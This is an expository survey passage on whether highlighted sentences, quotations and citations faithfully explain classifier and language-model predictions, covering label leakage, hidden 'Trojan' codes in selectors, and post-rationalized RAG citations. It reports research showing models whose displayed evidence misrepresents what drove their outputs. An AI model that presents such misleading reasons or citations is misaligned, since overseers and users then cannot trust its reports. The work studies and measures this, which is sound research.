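On FEVER, reading one sentence at a time barely reduced accuracy. Training on the annotators' marks raised sentence F1 by 12.2 points but accuracy by only 0.6, so the network could label claims nearly as well from sentences that the annotators hadn't marked. Some of those sentences may be good evidence, since the FEVER annotators missed much of it. Without training on the marks, some unselected sentences had confidences close to the maximum, which suggests that the network sometimes chose the displayed sentence by a narrow margin.

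The classifiers may also have relied heavily on the claim itself, since certain phrases in FEVER claims tend to go with one label. Glockner and colleagues tested them on 717 examples that other researchers had designed so that these phrases wouldn't help. F1 fell to 65.1 for the classifier trained without human marks and 67.8 for the one trained with them, compared with 64.5 for BERT on full text. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) reports that another network labelled 89.4% of FEVER claims correctly with the document and 75.7% without it.

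The single-sentence network rarely picked the option with no sentence, so its display would nearly always suggest that a sentence from the document had determined the prediction. But the network already computes logits for the claim alone, so a developer could compare them with the logits for the claim and the selected sentence to see how much the sentence changed the prediction.

### Why mixed reviews defeat the method

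Without human marks, accuracy on the film reviews was 60.6%, compared with 50% for always choosing one label. On the development set, the classifiers recognised 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones.

In the worked example, S2 is plainly favourable and the network classifies it sensibly, yet S2 accounts for 92% of the total loss because the review as a whole is negative. Training can reduce that loss by teaching the network that "fun to watch" is negative, or by making it less confident about praise. Either change makes it worse at recognising positive reviews. Similarly, criticism in positive reviews can make it worse at recognising negative ones. Glockner and colleagues don't explain why the classifiers ended up favouring "negative".

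In one real example, four sentences in a row praise a film's actors and scenes before the next begins "but the film ultimately fails", so no reader could infer the verdict from those four. In another, a favourable review of *Primary Colors*, the classifier selected "so really it's scary" instead of clear praise and output "negative".

FEVER and MultiRC are easier because a document generally contains evidence for or against an answer, not both, so the network only has to be less confident about irrelevant sentences. Glockner and colleagues also attribute part of the difficulty with reviews to their length and the small number available for training.

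Training with human marks raised accuracy on film reviews to 85.8%, probably because the marks directly lower the confidence assigned to unmarked praise, without teaching the network that praise is negative. Joint training without marks did better, with an F1 of 0.920 in DeYoung and colleagues' experiments. Its selector can pick words from anywhere in a review, so the predictor can use both praise and criticism. On FEVER, it reached only 0.718. Basing the label on a single sentence suits tasks in which one sentence can be enough to determine it.

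### What the selected sentences revealed about MultiRC

MultiRC questions are supposed to need at least two sentences, yet a network that reads one sentence at a time averaged 66.8% accuracy without human marks, against 67.7% for BERT on the full text. The average understates the network's performance because in one of the three runs it never selected a marked sentence and was 61.3% accurate. The other two runs reached 69.0% and 69.9%, at least as good as any of the three full-text runs.

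Glockner and colleagues then checked how often the selected sentence was one that annotators had marked, using the best single-sentence classifier of each kind.

| Correct label | Classifier's output | Marked sentence selected: no training on marks | Marked sentence selected: training on marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| True | False | 62.3% | 78.2% |
| False | True | 45.9% | 52.4% |
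| False | False | 36.2% | 80.3% |

When the classifier trained without marks correctly rejected an answer, it had usually selected a sentence that annotators hadn't marked. To find out whether this happened only with their method, Glockner and colleagues deleted all the marked evidence and ran the ordinary BERT classifier on what remained. It still classified 81.8% of the false answers correctly, but only 28.4% of the true ones. BERT apparently output "false" by default and needed evidence to output "true".

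People also reject answers that a text doesn't support, so this default makes some sense. But a marked sentence displayed beside "false" may have affected the output only because it didn't mention the answer. In one example, the question is what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and the proposed answer is "reading". The classifier trained without marks selected a sentence about Max and Mary's adventures, while the one trained with marks selected a sentence about Max chasing the squirrel, which looks like a much better explanation. Neither sentence mentions reading, and both classifiers correctly output "false".

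When the classifiers output "true" for an answer, the sentence they selected usually shared many words with that answer. One example tested whether Jenny and her friends fell asleep "in the water". The classifier trained without human marks selected "They changed into their bathing suits and went to the water" and output "true". The classifier trained on the marks selected a better sentence, "After several hours Jenny and her friends fell asleep", and correctly output "false".

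Glockner and colleagues tested a classifier that used only word overlap. They scored each sentence by the number of words it shared with the answer plus 0.4 times the number it shared with the question, and selected the highest-scoring sentence. They then gave a logistic regression only that sentence's two overlap counts. The regression's F1 was 58.1, compared with 67.3 for BERT on the full text and 36.3 for always choosing the more common label.

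BERT may have used similar shortcuts even when it could read the full text. The researchers grouped the test answers by how many of three single-sentence classifiers had labelled them correctly. Full-text BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the 2,314 answers that all three got right, but only 11.8, far worse than guessing, on the 641 that all three got wrong. Combining sentences should have helped most on those 641 answers. Some similarity is expected because all the classifiers started from the same pretrained network and would all be marked wrong on any mislabelled answers. Even so, the simplest explanation is that the same misleading cues led both kinds of classifier to make errors.

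A version that could select two sentences did not solve this. Without marks, it selected only one sentence 99.0% of the time. With marks, it selected two about half the time, but found both the complete marked evidence and the correct label in only 7.1% of cases. Glockner and colleagues paired the sentence selected by the version without marks with one extra sentence, and ran each sentence through the network separately.

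| Label from the pair | Same label from the shared sentence alone | Same label from the extra sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| True | 96.8% | 51.3% |
| False | 79.4% | 99.5% |

When the pair led to "true", the network almost never needed the extra sentence. It had apparently learned to select that sentence because annotators marked such sentences. Glockner and colleagues suggest that training on marks can therefore reduce faithfulness somewhat. The predictor received both sentences, as guaranteed, but a person who saw the pair would naturally assume that the classifier had combined them. Selecting the marked sentences is not evidence that the classifier did the reasoning the questions were meant to require.

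### Giving back the rest of the document

A sentence read alone loses its context. If S5 were the only sentence selected, the predictor couldn't resolve the pronoun "it". Glockner and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for faithfulness. They warn that someone could exploit it with a malicious text, and recommend always showing the selected sentence in its original context.

Atanasova and colleagues let their network read the whole document while it scores the sentences and predicts the label. When trained on human marks, it reached 71.4% accuracy on MultiRC and a sentence F1 of 78.3, compared with 51.4 for Glockner and colleagues' two-sentence version. But because the network can use any of the text, its reliance on the displayed sentences again has to be tested. On FEVER, its selections agreed almost perfectly with the human marks, with an F1 of 93.9, yet it kept its original label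 in 85.1% of cases whether it was given only the selected sentences or only the unselected ones. Many claims have other evidence in the document or can be guessed from their wording, which may explain much of this, but the selected sentences weren't necessary for most of the labels.

Brinner and Zarrieß also have the classifier read the full text, partly because classifiers restricted to selected text are often less accurate. Their model predicts the label and, in the same pass, scores every word's importance for each possible label. To train the scores, they fade out the unimportant words and reward the model if it still predicts the correct label, then fade out the important words and penalise it if it remains too confident. They argue that the highlights then explain the prediction instead of determining it. That is an advantage, but the training encourages faithful highlights without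 guaranteeing them, so any particular highlight may still omit text that the classifier used.

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers may accept this trade-off. The researchers trained a selector to find sentences about 18 kinds of evidence, such as injection equipment at the scene. They then trained two language models to predict whether a death was an overdose, using the report, the selected sentences or both. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

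| Language model | Report only | Selected sentences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.831 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the sentences alone aren't sufficient, though Qwen3 did as well with them as with the whole report. Both models did best with the report and the sentences together, the version the researchers favour.

They also want experts to be able to correct the selected sentences before the model makes its prediction. In one overdose case, the selector picked only two statements, one that no illicit drugs were found and one from the family that the person wasn't known to use drugs or alcohol, and the system answered "no". An expert could catch such a mistake, but removing a misleading sentence from the selection keeps it out of the prediction only if the model doesn't also read the report, where the sentence remains.

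## When the choice of sentences gives away the label

Even if a classifier reads only selected sentences, its label can still depend on text that isn't displayed. If the selector predicts the label from the full text and encodes it in its choice of sentences, the words in those sentences may hardly matter.

In an invented collection of 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, each review has two sentences, one ending in an exclamation mark and one in a full stop, so a review's punctuation carries no information about its label. The selector picks the sentence with the exclamation mark in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones.

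| Selected sentence ends in | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Full stop | 50 | 450 | 10% |

A predictor given only the final punctuation mark will be right 90% of the time if it outputs "positive" for an exclamation mark and "negative" for a full stop.

A positive review might read "The acting is superb. We saw it on a Tuesday!" and a negative one "The film ultimately fails. We saw it on a Tuesday!" For the positive review, the screen shows the remark about Tuesday, which would puzzle a reader. For the negative review, it shows "The film ultimately fails", which looks like an excellent explanation, although the predictor used only the full stop. The display does not show what led the selector to choose each sentence, which is the real evidence.

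Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, call this label leakage. If y is the label and x_S is the selected text, a selector has no label leakage when

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, and the selector chose S)

for every possible selection. In the example, the presence of an exclamation leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.5, but the fact that the selector chose it raises the probability to 0.9. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection leaks nothing about the label or the unselected text only if its probability depends on the selected text alone. The remark about Tuesday fails this condition, because the selector picks it beside praise and passes over it beside criticism.

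### From toy examples to trained models

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call the problem degeneration. In their toy example, the selector picks the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The selection is short and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label.

Yu and colleagues also looked for degeneration in Lei and colleagues' joint training, using comments on the appearance of beers. The selector tended to pick colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color", and leave out remarks like "thick lacing". Most of these comments begin with the colour, so they suspect that some colours had become a code for "positive" and others for "negative". Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier reading the full comments. The evidence is only suggestive, because drinkers may prefer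 some colours of beer.

The clearest demonstrations come from outside text. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a selector and predictor are trained together, the selection can encode the prediction. Oosterhuis and colleagues cite its example of a predictor that recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image. They also built an artificial task with ten binary inputs, for which they could calculate the best performance possible without leakage. All four existing methods they tested exceeded that limit, including one that Jethani and colleagues had designed to prevent leakage. Another predicted the label perfectly from only two inputs, which is impossible without leakage because of how the label is calculated.

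Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's label from only the positions of the selected words. The table gives the percentage of labels this classifier predicted correctly.

| Model | Stanford film snippets | IMDB film reviews | News topics | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Lei and colleagues (joint training) | 59.7 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 33.5 |
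| Jain and colleagues (separate training) | 52.2 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 38.9 |

The positions of the selected sentences alone usually predicted the label better than chance. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used them. If reviewers tend to put praise and criticism in different places, even a selector that picks real evidence will pick positions that correlate with the label. Training the selector and predictor separately seems to weaken this correlation on most datasets without removing it.

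Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect, such as through its position or the number of commas or capital letters it contains. A selector can also signal a default label by showing uninformative text whenever it finds no evidence for the other label.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth et al., 2021) constructs a case in which the highlight is worthless as an explanation. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and computes a label. The selector then picks the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the predictor can recover the label by counting words. In a less obvious version, the selector picks the three most positive words after a positive label and the three most negative words after a negative one. These highlights look reasonable,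 but the label still comes from the classifier that read the full text.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people must understand why a selector chose a passage before they can treat the passage as an explanation. To test how hard this is, they trained two models on the Stanford film snippets and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Even when the label stayed the same, the highlighted words changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples, then tried to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

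These results show that selectors are hard to predict, but not that their choices signal labels. A selector that switches between two equally good pieces of evidence would look just as unpredictable. Requiring that we understand the selector may also be stricter than necessary, because a choice that depended only on the selected text could not carry a hidden label, even if we didn't understand how the selector made it.

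### How an arbitrary pattern becomes a code

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training can produce such a code by accident. Early in training, a selector might happen to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor then learns to associate full stops with the positive label, which rewards the selector for picking more of them from positive reviews. In an example the paper calls cherry-picked, the entire rationale for a positive label is one full stop.

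Liu, Niu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns meaningless patterns, using beer reviews labelled for aroma. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each review without regard to the label, then trained a predictor on those fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little evidence about aroma and that the predictor trained on them had learned arbitrary patterns.

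The 95% did not carry over to validation reviews, which the researchers had kept out of training. The predictor had therefore overfitted to accidental features of the training fragments. It had not picked up a signal from the selector, which was not rewarded for sending one. The 58% may understate how much evidence the fragments contained, because a predictor trained on full reviews has had little training on fragments. The experiment shows that a predictor readily learns meaningless patterns, but not that a selector then reinforces them.

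Liu, Niu and colleagues look for codes in jointly trained models by training another selector, the attacker, to pick text that makes the predictor output the wrong label. In the invented collection, the attacker would succeed every time by picking the exclamation from negative reviews and the other sentence from positive ones. If the predictor relied on words like "superb" instead, the attacker would need to find praise in a negative review, and there may be none.

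The attacker also serves as a remedy. Training alternates between improving the attacker and improving the other two parts, with an extra penalty on the predictor. For a review x with label y, selected text s(x) and attacker's text a(x), the predictor's loss is

−ln p(y | s(x)) − ½ ln p(positive | a(x)) − ½ ln p(negative | a(x))

The last two terms are smallest when the predictor gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for the attacker's text.

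In the invented collection, the selector picks 500 exclamations, 450 of them from positive reviews. The attacker adds 500 more from negative reviews, each with a target of 0.5. The predictor's best probability of "positive" for an exclamation mark is now (450 + 250) / 1,000 = 0.70, down from 0.90. The code still gives the right label 90% of the time, but its loss is higher, so picking real evidence would now reduce the loss by more. The penalty discourages codes but doesn't rule them out.

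On beer reviews, the attacker fooled the predictor very often without the penalty and about 50% of the time with it. Adding the penalty to Lei and colleagues' method also made the selected words agree better with human marks. F1 rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points across nine tests on beer reviews and by 4.6 to 13.6 points on three sets of hotel reviews. Accuracy did not fall in any of the beer tests, so the main drawback is having to train a third network.

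All the text results come from one random seed. The F1 gains are indirect evidence, since they measure agreement with people. The attack success rate measures the problem more directly, but only against the kind of attacker the predictor had trained to resist.

### What other remedies prevent and cost

In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) make the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into vectors. The shared encoder learns from full texts as well as fragments, which should make it harder for the predictor to attach a label to a meaningless fragment. To test this, they trained the selector in advance to use a review's first word as a signal of its label.

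With the strongest planted code, a model with separate encoders labelled 87.6% of beer reviews correctly, but its highlights had an F1 of only 8.8 against human marks. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. With a shared encoder, accuracy was 84.8% and F1 was 51.0. Without a planted code, the two designs had F1 scores of 65.5 and 67.0, so sharing the encoder prevented most of the drop in F1, but not all.

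Sharing the encoder needs no extra network, but it lowered accuracy by three or four points on two of the three sets of hotel reviews. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that a shared encoder makes the predictor give the same output for all uninformative selections, but they assume the model fits the data perfectly. Adding the attacker to this design raised F1 by up to another 6.9 points.

Another option is to check the text the selector discards. Yu and colleagues train a second predictor on this text and penalise the selector unless the second predictor does much worse than the main one. This would work in the invented collection because the discarded sentence always ends in the opposite punctuation mark. The second predictor would also be right 90% of the time, so the penalty would push the selector away from the code.

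They tried the check on a selector that received a predicted label as an extra input, which makes signalling especially easy. On comments about beers' appearance, the check lowered the second predictor's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the main predictor's fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can pass the check by picking all the real evidence and adding a cue, such as the first word or the first two. The predictor may then use only the cue, while the real evidence makes the highlight more convincing to readers.

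Training with human marks penalizes the selector for senseless highlights, but it requires annotation. The selector can still base its choice on something the highlight doesn't show. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but annotators would avoid marking that word, so it picks "disappointed". The predictor receives this word and outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label, but the highlight doesn't show this dependence.

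The marks can also reveal the label. Annotator A0 already knew the label and marked only text that supported it, so a selector that imitates A0 well must first predict the label.

Glockner and colleagues score each sentence separately, so "We saw it on a Tuesday!" gets the same logits in every review. This blocks the simplest codes for signalling the label through the choice of sentence. But which sentence is displayed still depends on all the scores, and Oosterhuis and colleagues note that normalising scores across all candidates violates their condition for avoiding leakage.

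Suppose the network gives criticism a logit of 4 for "negative", any exclamation 2 for "positive", and praise 1 for "positive". It will label every review in the invented collection correctly if the other sentence in each is either praise or criticism. For the positive reviews, it will display the exclamation, which means only that no criticism outscored it. A developer can see this from that sentence's logits, which a separate selector would not provide. However, the network cannot combine sentences, and without human marks it did badly on mixed film reviews.

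Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selection method that provably leaks no information. It selects the input in small parts, bases each choice only on the parts already selected, and never withdraws a choice. It must therefore make its first choice without seeing any of the input. For a film review, the method could always begin with the last sentence and then decide whether to read another. If it had to display exactly one sentence, and any combination of sentences could occur, it could not use the text to choose that sentence. They tested the method on artificial data and on images, where it recognised a pair of trousers from two small patches. Long documents could require a lot of computation because the selector has to run again at each step.

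Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that a classifier first labels the full text and a selector then searches for a passage that leads the same classifier to the same label. The selection cannot influence the label because the label is assigned first, and accuracy does not suffer. But this method no longer guarantees that unselected text played no part in the prediction. Zheng and colleagues also object that a classifier may behave arbitrarily on partial texts, a risk that Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce by including randomly masked texts in training.

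Choosing a passage to fit a known label can also exaggerate the evidence for that label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation made with the true label can predict that label better than the full input does, because the explanation can omit evidence against the label. In the original film review, a selector looking for support for "negative" could show S4 and S5 and leave out the praise in S2 and S3. The classifier might then be more confident that the passage is negative than that the full review is.

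## Sentences that language models quote as their reasons

A developer can now classify a film review by asking a large language model for a label and the sentence that supports it. The model might answer "negative" and quote S4 ("The film ultimately fails"). A selector and a predictor would give similar output, but the predictor would receive only the selected sentences, while the language model receives the whole review. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, computing each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. It generates the quotation in the same way, so it may misquote the review or quote a sentence that had no effect on the label.

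A text search will catch a misquotation. Finding out whether the quoted sentence affected the label is harder, and it matters whether the model writes the quotation or the label first.

### Before the label, after it or in a separate call

Let x be the review, q the quotation and y the label.

| Arrangement | The model computes the label from | It computes the quotation from |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | x | x and y |
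| Quotation first | x and q | x |
| Separate call for the label | q | x |

If the model generates the label before the quotation, quoting S4 cannot have influenced the label, although S4 itself may have when the model processed the review.

If the model writes the quotation before the label, the quotation becomes part of the text from which it computes the label. But the rest of the review is also in that text, so the label may depend on S5 ("I cannot recommend it") even though the model quoted S4. A developer could test this by replacing the quotation with S2 ("The two leads are fun to watch") and letting the model continue. If it still outputs "negative", the quotation made little difference to the label.

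In the third arrangement, the developer starts a new conversation, provides only the quotation, and asks for the label. This gives the same guarantee as a predictor that reads only selected text, with the same risk that the choice of sentence gives away the label. A language model can also draw on its training, so if the quotation names a famous film, the label may come from the film's reputation.

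*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of ways to explain language models, calls the third arrangement "explain-then-predict" and groups the other two under "predict-and-explain". These names can be misleading, because a model that quotes first and then labels in the same response counts as "predict-and-explain".

### How well quoted words match human marks

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested four open-weight models: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the two main tasks, they asked for the label first and requested the supporting text only if the label was correct, so those results don't show how the models explain their mistakes.

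The first task was to classify single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, in English, Danish and Italian. The prompt asked for a limited number of words as support. In the second task, the models had to say whether a news article, averaging 945 tokens, contained evidence of a particular sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime, and then return the "parts of the text" that showed it. Neither prompt asked for whole sentences, and Brandl and Eberle compared the answers with human marks token by token.

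A third task reversed the order. The models received a claim about climate change and five statements from Wikipedia, marked the words that supported or contradicted the claim, and then labelled the claim. The table gives the range across the four models, with F1 averaged over the labels.

| Task | F1 for the label | Kappa with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, English | 0.98–1.00 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
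| Film sentences, Danish and Italian | 0.84–1.00 | About 0.3–0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 0.24–0.45 | 0.12–0.24 |

Models and people agreed most on short texts with obvious keywords. Among the forced-labour articles, agreement was higher for overtime and violence, where both pick out words like "hours" or "sexual", than for abuse of vulnerability, where the marked words are often general, like "workers". On the climate claims, the human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.36, which helps explain the models' low scores.

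Gemma3's supporting text generally agreed best with the text people marked, yet the model was the worst of the four at detecting abuse of vulnerability and abusive conditions. It could do both because Brandl and Eberle scored its supporting text only on articles it had labelled correctly. How well a model finds evidence in those articles is therefore weak evidence of how often it recognises the problem.

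### When the models' own quotations passed the deletion test

Brandl and Eberle then masked the quoted words a few at a time and tracked the probability of the correct answer minus that of the alternative. They compared the quotations with human marks and with two attribution methods, which score every input token. One multiplies each token's gradient by its vector, and the other uses relevance propagation. They left out the climate claims because they had no clear way to apply the attribution methods to a collection of separate statements.

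A list of quoted words does not rank them by importance, so the researchers built a ranking. At each step, they masked the remaining word whose masking most reduced the correct answer's lead. For the news articles, they masked three tokens at a time.

Masking the models' own quotations in this order caused the steepest fall over the first 5% to 10% of tokens, where the quotations did at least as well as the human marks. Relevance propagation consistently beat the gradient method but was worse than the quotations at finding the first few important words. A quotation can therefore identify text that affected the label even if the model wrote the quotation after choosing the label.

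The comparison between quotations and human marks is reasonably fair, since both were ranked in the same way. The attribution methods were at a disadvantage because their words were ranked by the methods' own scores, while the researchers ranked the quoted words by the effect that the test measures. When the researchers masked the quoted words in random order, the fall was smaller. The attribution methods also gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the prompt, which a model would have no reason to quote as evidence. Restricting these methods to the words of the article might narrow the gap.

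On the news articles, the correct answer's lead fell sharply and then partly recovered as masking continued. Brandl and Eberle suggest that these articles contain conflicting evidence, so removing one influential phrase can change what the others mean.

The most influential words from human marks tended to describe people's experiences, as in "girl describes how her boss", while those from the models' quotations included more facts and institutions, such as "The Global Slavery Index". Both kinds read like normal language, but the attribution methods picked out more isolated items, including the names of news agencies and photographers.

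Other studies are less favourable to quotations. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) compared prompted rationales with attribution methods on E-SNLI, FEVER and a set of medical biographies. The attribution methods usually agreed better with people, especially when the models had further training on the task. The paper also links the difficulty of testing faithfulness to collapsed predictions, where a model gives nearly every text the same label. Masking the rationale will then seldom change the label, whatever the rationale contains.

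In *SAE-Audit* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of clinical trials, such as whether a trial would be completed, and supported each prediction with up to five word-for-word quotations from the trial's protocol. After the researchers deleted the quoted passages, the model deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability for 37% of the protocols. Some of those passages may have been redundant, like S4 beside S5, and rounding in the stated probabilities could have concealed small changes. Even so, a reader who saw only the prediction and the quotations could not have told which predictions depended on the quoted text.

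### Words for and against the label

Researchers can also compare a language model's explanation with evidence from a simpler classifier. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, asked DeepSeek-R1 for a label and a free-text explanation, then checked which important words and short phrases from the document appeared in the explanation. The study did not test quoted sentences.

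To decide which words are important, Patil trained linear classifiers on the same datasets. Each word's contribution is

contribution = TF-IDF × coefficient

TF-IDF is a number that is higher when a word occurs often in this document and rarely in others. The coefficient is the weight the classifier has learned for that word and label. Suppose a linear classifier processes the film review with these invented numbers:

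| Word | TF-IDF | Coefficient for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| fun | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| lovely | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |

The total is 0.6, so the classifier outputs "negative". "Fails" supports that label, while "fun" and "lovely" oppose it. If the language model explains its own label by saying that the reviewer thinks the film fails, it has mentioned the one supporting word and neither of the opposing ones.

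Patil took up to five supporting and five opposing words or word pairs from each document and calculated the share that appeared in the explanation. The table gives the averages with logistic regression as the linear classifier.

| Dataset | Supporting words: correct answers | Supporting words: wrong answers | Opposing words: correct answers | Opposing words: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
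| Types of Wikipedia entry | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News topics | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of correct answers mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones on all three datasets. The pattern held with an SVM, and with three or seven words instead of five. Patil concludes that the explanations are systematically related to predictive evidence in the text, not just unconstrained storytelling.

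Patil calculates the contributions for the label that the linear classifier predicts, which may not be the language model's label, so the last two columns don't establish that the model undermines its own wrong answers. Suppose the language model calls the film review positive because the leads are "fun" and the score is "lovely", but the linear classifier calls it negative. Both words then count as opposing evidence, even though they support the language model's answer. The two systems probably disagree more often when the language model is wrong, and that alone could produce much of the pattern.

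Patil also deleted words from the news articles and ran the language model again. Its accuracy was 85.4% with random words deleted, 84.8% with supporting words deleted and 87.7% with opposing words deleted. The words mattered to the language model, but the linear classifier's prediction determined which ones to delete. When that prediction was right, deleting the opposing words pushed the language model towards the correct answer. Part of the 2.3-point gain over random deletion may therefore come from information about the label that the deletions carried. Patil says the method measures agreement with outside evidence and does not directly test faithfulness.

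### Citations that support an answer without having produced it

Much recent work on quoted evidence concerns systems that retrieve documents, answer a question from them and cite a source for each statement. *Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which estimates what text affected the model's output.

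In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct, but the model may have learned the answer in training and attached a matching document afterwards. They call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than the meaning of "faithful" used for classifiers, which doesn't require the displayed text to be good evidence.

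Researchers tested Command R+, a language model built to cite its sources, for post-rationalization, which means finding a source to fit an answer rather than drawing the answer from the source. They took a few words from a statement in the model's answer, added them to a document that the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for 12% of statements when the document was random, and for 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

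Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without planted words. The model received five passages of about 100 tokens each and had to end each sentence of its answer with one citation. For example, when asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about Ledger's films. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the original passage was still there.

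| Dataset | Sentences tested | Citation moved to the planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 2.9% |

Without the planted words, none of these citations moved. The control mattered more in another version of the test, which planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The researchers chose passages that the model had cited in every case before the planting. Afterwards, it cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for passages of this kind without such a control, so their figure is hard to interpret.

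Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one in seven citations for Wikipedia-based questions as unfaithful, but their test supports only the narrower conclusion that a few matching words can redirect a citation. The model might have used the passage about Ledger both times, in which case its first citation was faithful and only the second was wrong. A citation that stays in place could also be post-rationalized, since the model may have learned the answer in training. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may be following the instruction to answer from the passages when it cites one that now contains words from its answer.

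They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The rates fell by at most 1.6 percentage points on any dataset, and the only statistically significant change was an increase of 3.0 points. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

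van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked simple questions such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. An important early step was matching the name in the question with the same name in the document. The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive.

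When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had omitted, and its accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that adding a citation is partly separate from producing the answer. The result doesn't show that the model answered without using the documents, and most of the evidence comes from one small model and very simple facts.

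### Choosing citations by deletion

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletion to improve citations of individual sentences. Their model reads a document with numbered sentences and, after each statement in its answer, writes the numbers of the sentences that support it. For a statement r, a set of cited sentences E and a full document C, they score the citation as

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

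The reward is high if the model would probably write the same statement from the cited sentences alone but not from the rest of the document. It combines sufficiency with comprehensiveness, so it can handle some redundancy. In the film review, the earlier classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.94 from S4 alone and 0.93 from everything else, so citing S4 would earn a reward of only 0.01. If S4 and S5 together gave 0.93 and the rest of the review gave 0.20, citing both would earn 1.54.

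Chuang and colleagues had the model write ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 on five sets of long documents. The statements themselves did not change, so this gain came entirely from better reporting of the evidence. Training the model to prefer the better citations instead raised F1 to 77.9, and using both methods raised it to 79.1.

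However, another language model, GPT-4o, judged the citations by whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The F1 scores therefore measure support, while the reward measures how much the model's statements depend on the cited sentences. The gains suggest that the two often coincide, but they do not show how often the final citations are to sentences that the model used.

The same experiments compared asking a model for its sources with finding them by deletion. When prompted to cite, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an F1 of 19.7. ContextCite, a method that deletes random parts of the document and estimates how much each sentence affected the output, reached 68.9 with the same model, using 256 runs per estimate. The model's trouble with the required citation format may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o reached 65.6 when prompted, so the advantage of deletion probably depends on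 how well a model can cite.
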